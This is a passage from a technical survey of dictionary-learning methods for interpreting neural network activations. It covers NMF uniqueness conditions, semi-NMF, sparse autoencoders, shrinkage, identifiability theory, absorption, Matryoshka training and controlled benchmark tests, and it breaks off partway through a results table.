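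Donoho and Stodden proved a uniqueness theorem for images made of movable parts. NMF recovers every part in every position if the images meet three conditions:

1. Each image is a sum of parts with non-negative strengths.
2. Each part in each position has a pixel that lights up for it and for nothing else. They call this separability.
3. The collection contains every combination of positions.

Donoho and Stodden tested their theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. NMF separated all 16 limb positions but left traces of the torso in several atoms. The torso appears in every drawing, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because each limb is always in exactly one of its four positions, adding the torso to all four atoms for one limb reconstructs the drawings just as well as giving the torso its own atom.

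ICA's model does not fit these drawings, because a limb can be in only one position at a time, which makes the strengths dependent. This favours NMF for language models, where some features also exclude one another. The other conditions are harder to meet. With neurons in place of pixels, separability requires every feature to have a neuron that responds to it alone. These methods are used because neurons are polysemantic, and a layer that met the condition would already have a readable neuron for each feature. The third condition would require all combinations of features to occur, including unlikely ones. A feature that is present on every input would cause the same problem as the torso.

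Later papers also call the codes separable when each feature occurs alone on at least one input. Without a condition on the atoms, this does not guarantee a unique factorisation. In the table, the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) each occur alone, but the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit the data. The factorisation is unique if both the atoms and the codes are separable, but *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes this as a strong requirement that most data sets do not satisfy.

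A weaker condition is enough. A set of codes for r atoms is "sufficiently scattered" if the cone around the codes contains every non-negative h with

h₁ + h₂ + … + hᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖h‖

and also meets a mild technical requirement. The inequality describes a round cone that just touches each face of the non-negative region. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives the resulting theorem: an exact NMF is unique, apart from the order and scale of the atoms, if both the codes and the rows of W are sufficiently scattered and the number of atoms equals the rank of X.

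With three features, the codes can be sufficiently scattered even if no feature ever occurs alone. Suppose each input contains one feature at strength 1, another at strength a, and none of the third, and that all six such combinations occur. The codes are then sufficiently scattered if a is below 0.5. The same calculation applies to neurons, so six neurons that each respond fully to one feature and at 40% strength to another would also meet the condition. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) notes that with only two atoms the condition coincides with separability, so it is no easier to meet.

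For activations, the weaker condition means that each feature must be completely absent from some inputs, and the other features must occur in varied proportions across those inputs. There must also be neurons that do not respond to the feature at all but respond to varied mixtures of the others. The condition allows polysemantic neurons but not superposition, because the rank of X cannot exceed the number of neurons. The theorem also covers only exact factorisations, whereas NMF on a trained network normally leaves some error.

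### Layers with negative activations

NMF suits a layer that ends in a ReLU because the layer's outputs are never negative. It does not suit a transformer's residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds positive and negative numbers. It also does not suit many MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, because their activations often include both positive and negative values across different architectures (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*).

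NMF is poorly suited to the residual stream both because activations can be negative and because their coordinates, like those of word embeddings, have no special status. An equally valid choice of coordinates would change which entries are negative and which dictionary NMF finds. ICA avoids this because whitening removes the effect of any such change.

The simplest workaround is to add a constant to every entry so that none is negative. If a neuron's lowest value is −3, adding 3 turns a reading of 0 into 3, and the neuron now looks active on inputs where it was inactive. The constant is present in every activation, like the swimmer's torso, and can end up in any atom. Adding it also turns existing zeros into positive values, and uniqueness depends on zeros. Donoho and Stodden's argument shows that, with as many atoms as neurons, data without any zeros never determine the cone.

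Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tried shifting on Wave, a data set of 5,000 entries in two classes, and measured how well the strengths sorted the entries into their classes. Shifting lowered accuracy from 0.590 to 0.503 for their semi-NMF method, and from 0.574 to 0.530 for a more constrained version.

Another workaround replaces each neuron with two, one holding its positive values and the other the sizes of its negative values. The activation (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3) for the positive values and (2, 0) for the negative ones. Zeros stay zero, but the contributions of different features no longer always add. If one feature raises a neuron by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the neuron's value is 0 and so are both of its replacements, whereas adding the features' separate contributions would give 2 and 2. A feature whose strength can be positive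 or negative also needs two atoms after the split.

### Semi-NMF

Ding and colleagues' own solution, semi-NMF, requires only the strengths in H to be non-negative. X and W may have entries of either sign, so a feature can raise some neurons and lower others, but an input cannot contain a negative amount of it.

They arrived at the method from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k groups and represents it by the group's average. That is already a factorisation X ≈ WH, with the averages as atoms and a code that has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Semi-NMF lets the code take any non-negative values. Its algorithm alternates two updates:

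W ← XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

H ← H ∘ √( [(WᵀX)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H] / [(WᵀX)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H] )

Here M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the rest to zero, and M⁻ does the same with the absolute values of the negative entries. The first line finds the best W for the current codes by ordinary least squares. The second line never increases the error. When all the numbers are non-negative, it becomes Lee and Seung's update with the square root of the ratio in place of the ratio, which makes the steps smaller.

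Because semi-NMF allows atoms with negative entries, the data no longer determine the atoms. Non-negative strengths still require the data to lie inside the cone spanned by the atoms, but that cone no longer has to stay inside the non-negative region, and Donoho and Stodden observe that every cone fits inside a wider one. For example, semi-NMF can also fit the five activations that had a unique NMF solution with the atoms (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which rebuild (1, 0) exactly with strengths ⅔ and ⅓. It can also use still wider pairs.

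Gillis (2014) showed in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that semi-NMF with r atoms can always match the best factorisation with r − 1 atoms and no sign constraints, so requiring non-negative strengths restricts the fit very little. One extra atom is enough because it can point opposite to the sum of the others. Suppose d₃ = −(d₁ + d₂), and we want to reconstruct −d₁ + 2d₂. The three atoms add up to zero, so we can add 1 to every strength without changing the reconstruction, which turns (−1, 2, 0) into (0, 3, 1). Gillis also proved that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one atom, and that sometimes no best solution exists.

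On a small matrix of seven data points, Ding and colleagues found that semi-NMF with two atoms had an error of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorisation. They took this as evidence that semi-NMF gains interpretability with almost no loss of accuracy, but it could equally mean that the constraint excludes very little.

Choosing among the solutions therefore requires another criterion, usually sparsity. In the example, the atom (1, 0) rebuilds the activation (1, 0) with one non-zero strength, whereas the wider pair needs two. Semi-NMF does not produce sparse codes by itself. Across Ding and colleagues' seven data sets, 82% to 99.9% of its strengths were non-zero. Their more constrained version, convex-NMF, requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points, which prevents the cone from spreading beyond the data. It left 49% to 64% of the strengths non-zero.

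Shafran and colleagues instead make the atoms sparse. After each step, they keep the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This also favours (1, 0) over (2, −1), but it assumes that a feature involves few neurons, which only makes sense in a layer where the neuron basis is meaningful. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they compared keeping 1%, 5% and 10% of the entries. Keeping 1% was best for steering the model's text towards a concept in all five layers they tested. For detecting concepts, 10% was best in four of six layers, though the differences were small compared with the variation between atoms.

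### Sparse NMF

Ordinary NMF may need help with sparsity as well. In Lee and Seung's first demonstration, on photographs of faces, the atoms resembled lips, noses and eyes. *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002) argued that non-negativity alone does not explain such parts and that sparseness matters too. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, then let the researcher set the sparseness directly. For a list of n numbers, Hoyer's measure is

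sparseness(v) = (√n − Σ|vᵢ| / √(Σvᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer's sparseness measure is 0 if all the entries of a vector have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. The researcher can fix this value for each atom, for each atom's strengths across the data, or for both.

*Learning Image Components for Object Recognition* (Spratling, 2006) tested eight NMF algorithms on artificial images with known parts. Each 8 × 8 pixel image could contain any of 16 horizontal or vertical bars, each present with probability ⅛. The pixel where two bars crossed was no brighter than the rest of either bar, so the parts did not add up. Ordinary NMF with 32 atoms returned fragments of bars and represented some bars several times. It did much better when brightness added up at the crossings or when horizontal and vertical bars never appeared together. This matters for activations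 because NMF relies on the additive part of the axis assumption.

Hoyer's constraint overcame the problem in the original test. With 100 training images, NMF found an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars when the constraint applied only to the atoms, and all 16 when it applied to both atoms and strengths. Spratling then made the bars unequal, with one bar in each direction nine pixels wide and the others one pixel wide. Vertical bars appeared a quarter as often as horizontal ones. The best of the eight algorithms found all the bars in only one trial out of 25, while a neural network that Spratling had helped to develop found them all in 18.

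Spratling's explanation is that fixing the sparseness of the atoms favours parts of similar size, and fixing the sparseness of the strengths favours parts of similar frequency. Depending on the settings, Hoyer's method could find every bar in every trial or none at all. Features in a language model probably differ far more in frequency than these bars did, and a researcher who does not already know the features cannot tune the settings by checking the results against them.

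### The number of atoms and the starting point

The researcher must also choose the number of atoms, and unlike in PCA, changing that number can change every atom. For the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), the best single atom points along (1, 1). No exact solution with two atoms includes that direction, because both atoms must lie at or beyond the outermost activations. In Spratling's original bars test, reducing the number of atoms from 32 to the correct 16 helped some algorithms and slightly harmed others.

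The starting point matters because the updates only find local optima. Ding and colleagues start from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every strength, because most strengths would otherwise be exactly zero and a multiplicative update cannot change a zero. Shafran and colleagues compared three starting points on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, a k-means start needed 1,484 iterations, a start based on the singular value decomposition (the calculation behind PCA) needed 2,474, and a random start needed 3,325. All three scored similarly on detection and steering, which suggests that their atoms were of similar quality, though the atoms themselves may have differed.

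### Solving for a code or computing it

An SAE's code is usually non-negative and its atoms can have entries of either sign, so an SAE is closer to semi-NMF with sparse codes than to NMF. The main difference is that NMF and semi-NMF solve for each activation's code, whereas an SAE computes it in one pass with a trained encoder.

Solving for each code can be more accurate than using projection and a ReLU. In the superposition example with three arrows, projection and a ReLU gave features 1 and 2 half their true strength of 1. Among the non-negative codes that reproduce the activation exactly, the one with the smallest total is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. Barez and colleagues describe speed as the main advantage of an SAE's encoder over classical methods that solve for each code, though the encoder's codes may be less sparse.

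Solving the factorisation takes more computation as the dataset grows. With only 100 atoms, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would require 800 billion strengths, and the standard algorithm updates all of them at every iteration. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 atoms and left larger dictionaries to future work. For a new activation, the researcher must hold W fixed and repeat the update for H until its values settle, while an SAE needs only one pass through its encoder.

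## What sparse autoencoders recover

SAEs grew out of sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 to model how cells in the visual cortex might represent images. Sparse coding starts from the same equation as ICA and NMF, x ≈ Ds, but looks for codes in which most entries are zero. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its objective for each activation as

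‖x − Ds‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute strengths times a number λ chosen by the researcher. The three codes that gave the same activation in the superposition example have sums of 1, 4 and 2, so the penalty is smallest for the correct one.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds D fixed and searches for the best code for each activation, typically by starting from zeros and repeating a small correction that reduces the error and then shrinks every strength towards zero. It then holds the codes fixed, updates the atoms and rescales each to length 1. Without the rescaling, doubling an atom and halving its strengths would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. On small patches of photographs, the atoms look like short edges at various orientations,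 similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

### The autoencoder

An SAE replaces the search for each code with a formula. Its encoder computes every latent in one step, and its decoder adds up the atoms:

sᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ + b

The encoder weights wᵢ are separate from the atom dᵢ, although the two often point in similar directions. Gradient descent on batches of activations adjusts the weights, biases and atoms together. Unlike NMF, this training has no stored codes to update.

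Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁‖d₁‖ + s₂‖d₂‖ + … + sₘ‖dₘ‖)

Multiplying each strength by the length of its atom has the same purpose as fixing the lengths at 1. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live latents.

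### Shrinkage and the ways to avoid it

The L1 penalty distorts the strengths even when the SAE has found the right atom. Suppose an activation is exactly a times an atom of length 1. A strength of s then gives a loss of (a − s)² + λs, which is lowest at

s = a − λ/2

or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and a true strength of 0.1 disappears. Statisticians have known this effect, called shrinkage, since the 1990s from regression with an L1 penalty.

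Later designs limit the number of active latents without penalising their strengths. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so inputs have k active latents on average, but individual inputs can have more or fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent fires and another to determine how strongly.

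The table applies four of these rules to the same readings from four latents on two tokens. The atoms are perpendicular in the L1 row.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before any rule | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| L1 penalty with λ = 2 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
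| JumpReLU with thresholds 1, 1, 1 and 0.4 | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Each rule has its own bias. The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength, so weak features lose proportionally more. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, however many features the input contains, so it drops a strong latent from the first token and keeps a negligible one on the second. BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across the batch, which puts features with small strengths at a disadvantage. It also makes a token's code depend on the rest of the batch during training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training. JumpReLU can adapt to weak features, but it misses any occurrence of a feature that falls below its threshold.

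No activation function is best on every measure. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU is consistently better when the reconstruction replaces the original activation in the running model. They also note that correcting shrinkage does not ensure that the dictionary atoms are right.

All these rules normally allow only positive strengths, so an SAE needs two opposite atoms for a feature whose strength can take either sign, as NMF does after each neuron is split in two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a version of TopK that keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative. On artificial data with positive and negative strengths, it cut the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318. On activations from Pythia-160M,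 a small open language model, the error rose slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177, possibly because few of that model's features have strengths of both signs.

### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

Sparsity can determine a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, and unlike ICA it does not need independent strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every activation is exactly x = Ds and that each code has at most k non-zero entries. Any other dictionary that reconstructs the data with codes this sparse must then have the same atoms, apart from order, sign and scale, provided that two conditions hold:

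1. No two different codes with at most k non-zero entries produce the same activation.
2. The data include enough activations, with varied strengths, from enough different combinations of features.

When k = 1, every activation is a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on m lines through the origin, and any other dictionary that fits them with k = 1 needs an atom along each line. When k = 2, the activations lie in planes, one for each pair of features that occurs. The atom for feature 1 lies along the line where the plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3. If features 1 and 2 always occur together, the data determine the plane they span, but other pairs of atoms within that plane fit equally well.

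The first condition requires the atoms to be sufficiently distinct. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) has the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41), each with two non-zero entries, so sparsity can't decide between them. Almost every dictionary avoids such ties if the activation has at least 2k dimensions. When there is noise, near-ties also matter, and theorists usually assume a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

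(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖Ds‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for some small δ and every s with at most 2k non-zero entries. The limit is 2k because two codes with k non-zero entries can differ in up to 2k places. The inequality holds if any 2k atoms are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theorem to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. They also showed that the data need not contain every combination of features, as long as, for each feature, the combinations that include it have no other feature in common. For example, 100 features could form a ring in which only neighbours occur together.

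The researcher does not need to know the number of features. If a dictionary with 110 atoms fits the data from this ring, it must contain at least 90 of the 100 true atoms, up to the noise. Under different assumptions, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result, that the data determine the smallest set of features that explains them.

These proofs require far more data than any experiment could collect. One of Hillar and Sommer's bounds requires k + 1 activations from every combination of k features. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, that is about 10⁹⁸ activations. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires fewer combinations but still an enormous number of activations from each. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that on the order of n log n activations are enough for a dictionary with n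 atoms in n dimensions and random sparse codes, but that case excludes superposition.

### From the theorem to a trained SAE

A trained SAE falls short of these assumptions. The theorem applies to dictionaries that reconstruct the data almost exactly, but Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Gradient descent may also stop at a dictionary that is worse than the best one, and a one-step encoder may not find the sparsest code even when the dictionary is correct.

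Nelson and colleagues adapted the theory to SAEs. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and the same codes. They prove that an SAE is identifiable when the reconstruction error is low, the combinations of active latents are varied enough, and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that occur. The last condition is much easier to check than the original version, which requires the property to hold for every possible combination.

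Two encoders that share the same atoms can still activate different latents on the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this even when both encoders reconstruct the data equally well, as in the tie above. Ordinary TopK SAEs did not meet the paper's standard in practice. In pairs of runs on Pythia-160M, only about 40% of the latents active in at least one run were active in both. Even perfect agreement would show only that the procedure is stable, since two runs can make the same mistake.

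### Why activations might have this form

These theorems assume that x = Ds. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a trained network might satisfy this equation. The argument starts from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about images generated by a non-linear process from hidden variables z, such as the objects in a scene. Under certain assumptions about how the classes cluster, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss on these images has activations that are a linear function of the hidden variables, x = Az.

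Training does not determine the axes, because the final layer of weights can undo any invertible change of coordinates, as with word embeddings. On this account, training turns a non-linear problem into a linear one, and sparse coding then uses the sparsity of the hidden variables to find their directions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that non-linear ICA has no unique solution, but the account avoids this problem because the class labels supply extra information.

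Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the classification theorem and the sparse coding step. The theorem assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and are not sparse, but sparse coding needs sparse variables. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect linearity in one idealised case, and extending it to an SAE's overcomplete dictionary is still a conjecture.

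They also tested additivity directly in an image classifier. Adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball closely approximated the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sums were significantly closer to the combined picture's activations than a baseline was, and the same test on raw pixels found no effect. Ten examples are too few to show how often additivity fails.

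### The amortisation gap

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same learned encoder to every input instead of solving for each input's best sparse code separately. This is called amortisation, and the amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes. O'Neill and Klindt proved that an SAE with more features than dimensions always has this gap, even when a full search could recover every code exactly.

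To prove this, let gᵢⱼ be the amount that feature j, at strength 1, adds to the reading of latent i before the ReLU. When feature i occurs alone, the reading must be 1, so gᵢᵢ = 1. When features i and j occur together, the reading must still be 1, so gᵢᵢ + gᵢⱼ = 1 and gᵢⱼ = 0. Each latent's reading must therefore depend only on its own feature. That requires m linearly independent sets of encoder weights, but an activation with n dimensions allows only n, and m is larger than n. O'Neill and Klindt's proof leaves out biases, but adding one still gives gᵢⱼ = 0, because the bias appears in both equations and cancels.

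In the three-arrow example, a one-step encoder (projection followed by a ReLU) halved the strengths of features 1 and 2. A second step can correct for the interference. At strength 0.5, feature 2 would lower the reading for feature 1 by 0.25, so the encoder adds 0.25 back and gets 0.75. Further steps give 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97, approaching the correct value of 1, while feature 3 stays at zero.

The theorem does not quantify the gap, and a one-step encoder can still identify the right features, as it does here. When only one feature is present, it also recovers the correct strength. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) generalises this case. When features are so sparse that nearly every input contains at most one, an SAE can recover them fully, provided that it has enough latents and the projections between different atoms are zero or negative. When several features are present, interference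 can shrink their recovered strengths or reduce them to zero, even without an L1 penalty.

Several experiments have measured how much a better encoder helps. O'Neill and Klindt generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the methods had to learn both atoms and codes, the correlation between estimated and true feature strengths was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. They also trained two SAEs with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2, one with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. With both SAEs at an L0 of about 40, the extra layer lowered the normalised error from 0.062 to 0.051. Automated interpretability scores for 200 random latents were similar, which is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders find less interpretable features.

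Nelson and colleagues used an encoder that corrects its code over five steps. On artificial data with randomly chosen atoms, this cut the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001, and independent runs agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the latents active in different runs fell from 53% to 38%. They attribute the drop to difficulties in training.

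*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept a trained dictionary and replaced only the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time, each time picking the one that best matches what remains of the activation and then refitting their strengths. For the most compressed dictionaries, loss recovered rose by 0.073 on the language model Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. The search processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

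*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about replacing the encoder. It used artificial data to test whether methods could recover the true codes for combinations of features absent from training. A full search was nearly perfect with the true dictionary but fell short with an SAE's dictionary, because many of the SAE's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Classical sparse coding learned better atoms in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

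The two results are compatible because they are measurements of different things. For a given dictionary, a better search can reduce the error whether or not the atoms are correct, but it can't recover true strengths for atoms that are wrong. A better encoder during training can help with both, as Nelson and colleagues showed on artificial data, because training adjusts the atoms to fit the codes.

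### Absorption

A perfect encoder would not solve every problem, because the correct code is sometimes not the sparsest one. Let P be the feature "punctuation mark" and C the feature "comma". C occurs only when P does. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1 whenever they are present. Two dictionaries then reconstruct all the data exactly:

| Atoms | Code for other punctuation | Code for a comma | L1 cost of a comma |
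|---|---|---|---|
| d_P and d_C | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| d_P and (d_P + d_C)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | √2, about 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower loss for any positive λ. TopK and the other rules that count active latents have the same problem, because the second dictionary represents a comma with one latent instead of two. A one-step encoder can produce the wrong code exactly. If the encoder weights for the first latent are d_P − d_C, its activation is 1 for other punctuation and 0 for a comma.

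This error is called absorption. The second latent still identifies commas, but the first, which looks like a punctuation detector, does not fire on them, so anyone who uses it to find punctuation will miss every comma. If P is stronger than C, the first latent still fires, but only with the difference between the two strengths. Steering the model with the second atom would add "punctuation mark" along with "comma".

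Absorption is consistent with the identifiability theorems, which require that the combinations containing a feature have no other feature in common. Every combination that includes C also includes P, so C violates this requirement. The data determine the plane that contains d_P and d_C, and they determine d_P because P also occurs without C. They do not determine where in the plane the other atom lies, so the sparsity rule selects it, and it selects the sum d_P + d_C. Features in language often form such hierarchies, so this violation is likely common.

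Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small language model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent was specific to that name. Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which specialised latents replace the general one completely.

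David Chanin and colleagues named the problem absorption in 2024 and devised a test based on the first letters of tokens. They trained linear classifiers on the activations to find a direction for each letter, identified the latents that match it, and counted how often those latents fail to activate on a token starting with that letter while a latent specific to the token activates instead. Bussmann and colleagues applied the test to SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and found an absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40. First letters may be an especially severe case, because every token has one and a large SAE has many latents for individual tokens.

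### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are Bussmann and colleagues' answer to absorption. Training divides the latents into nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. In the punctuation example, suppose the smallest group contains only the first latent. With the absorbed code, that latent is silent on a comma, so the smallest group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. With the faithful code, the error is 1. This difference can outweigh the saving from using fewer latents.

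Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell only from 72% to 70%. Training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAEs also did better than six other designs at removing a chosen concept without affecting other concepts. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse.

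*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), summarising the SAEBench results, reports that Matryoshka SAEs show much less absorption and perform at or near the top on several tasks, but concludes that they do not fully resolve the problems of SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that they also introduce a new error. A small group has too few latents for all the features, so each of its atoms mixes in parts of related features that have no latent of their own.

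Suppose, in the punctuation example, that 20% of punctuation marks are commas and a single latent has to represent every punctuation mark at strength 1. The best atom is the average activation, d_P + 0.2d_C, which has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the correct atom d_P. The smallest group therefore learns a punctuation atom that includes some of the comma direction, d_C.

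Hedging and absorption push the encoder weights in opposite directions, so their effects can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* exploits this by giving the nested losses unequal weights. A multiplier of about 0.75, compounded across the groups, outperformed both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of removing concepts. In a toy model with known features, the right balance recovered them almost perfectly. In a language model, the true features are unknown, so the researcher has to choose the multiplier by benchmark scores.

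## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders

Theory does not establish how close a trained SAE comes to the true dictionary. Some controlled experiments measure this on artificial activations made from known features, so researchers can count how many of those features an SAE finds. Others change one thing about the SAE or the network, such as the random initialization, and check whether the result changes as it should.

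### Known features

In 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture ran an early controlled test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and combined about five of them to make each activation. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the directions when the penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. It also worked with dictionaries several times too large. If the penalty was too low, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still find the wrong directions. The results were less clear on activations from a small language model. Dictionaries of different sizes had little in common, and the team could not tell whether the SAEs had found real features.

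*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder problem. The true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same sizes as in the ICA example, with about 20 present at a time. They occurred independently, with strengths close to 1. Four SAE designs each had the correct number of latents and the correct average L0. The researchers then compared every true feature with its closest atom.

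When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any atom. In a second data set, the most common features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. On this data, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

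Even ICA's limit of 100 components is more than thirty times what BatchTopK found at equal frequencies.

It is unclear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. But the limit is wrong for most inputs, because the true number of features per input varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with correlated features and hierarchies. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between true features and their closest atoms was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

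### How good reconstruction can hide poor recovery

A large dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.67 even if all its atoms are wrong. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each of the 20 atoms in a code removes only 5% of the squared error left by the atoms before it, the remaining error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the explained variance is 0.64.

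A one-step encoder would also get many codes wrong even with the true dictionary. When 20 features of strength 1 are present, projecting the activation onto any one feature's direction picks up interference with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 400 absent features then have projections above 0.5, though only 20 features are present. The training loss may therefore be barely lower for the true dictionary than for a wrong one. In the Conjecture data, the interference was only about 0.08, compared with an average feature strength of 0.5, which probably made those features much easier to find.

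Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test could only be harder, because their features were independent and those of a real network are not. Correlations do make recovery harder, but features may interfere with each other less in a real layer than in their artificial data. The same formula gives interference of 0.26 for a layer with 2,304 dimensions and 160 features present at once.

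There is a simpler explanation when features occur with unequal frequencies. Squared error weights each feature by how often it occurs. In the second data set, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%, so an SAE can miss most of the features with little increase in error.

### Random atoms and random encoders

On a real network researchers cannot count recovered features, but they can check whether a benchmark notices when an SAE has been prevented from learning them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, alongside three restricted versions:

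- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the atoms keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and atoms learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The editing test, RAVEL, changes the code for a word such as "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan while still giving French as its language.

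| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
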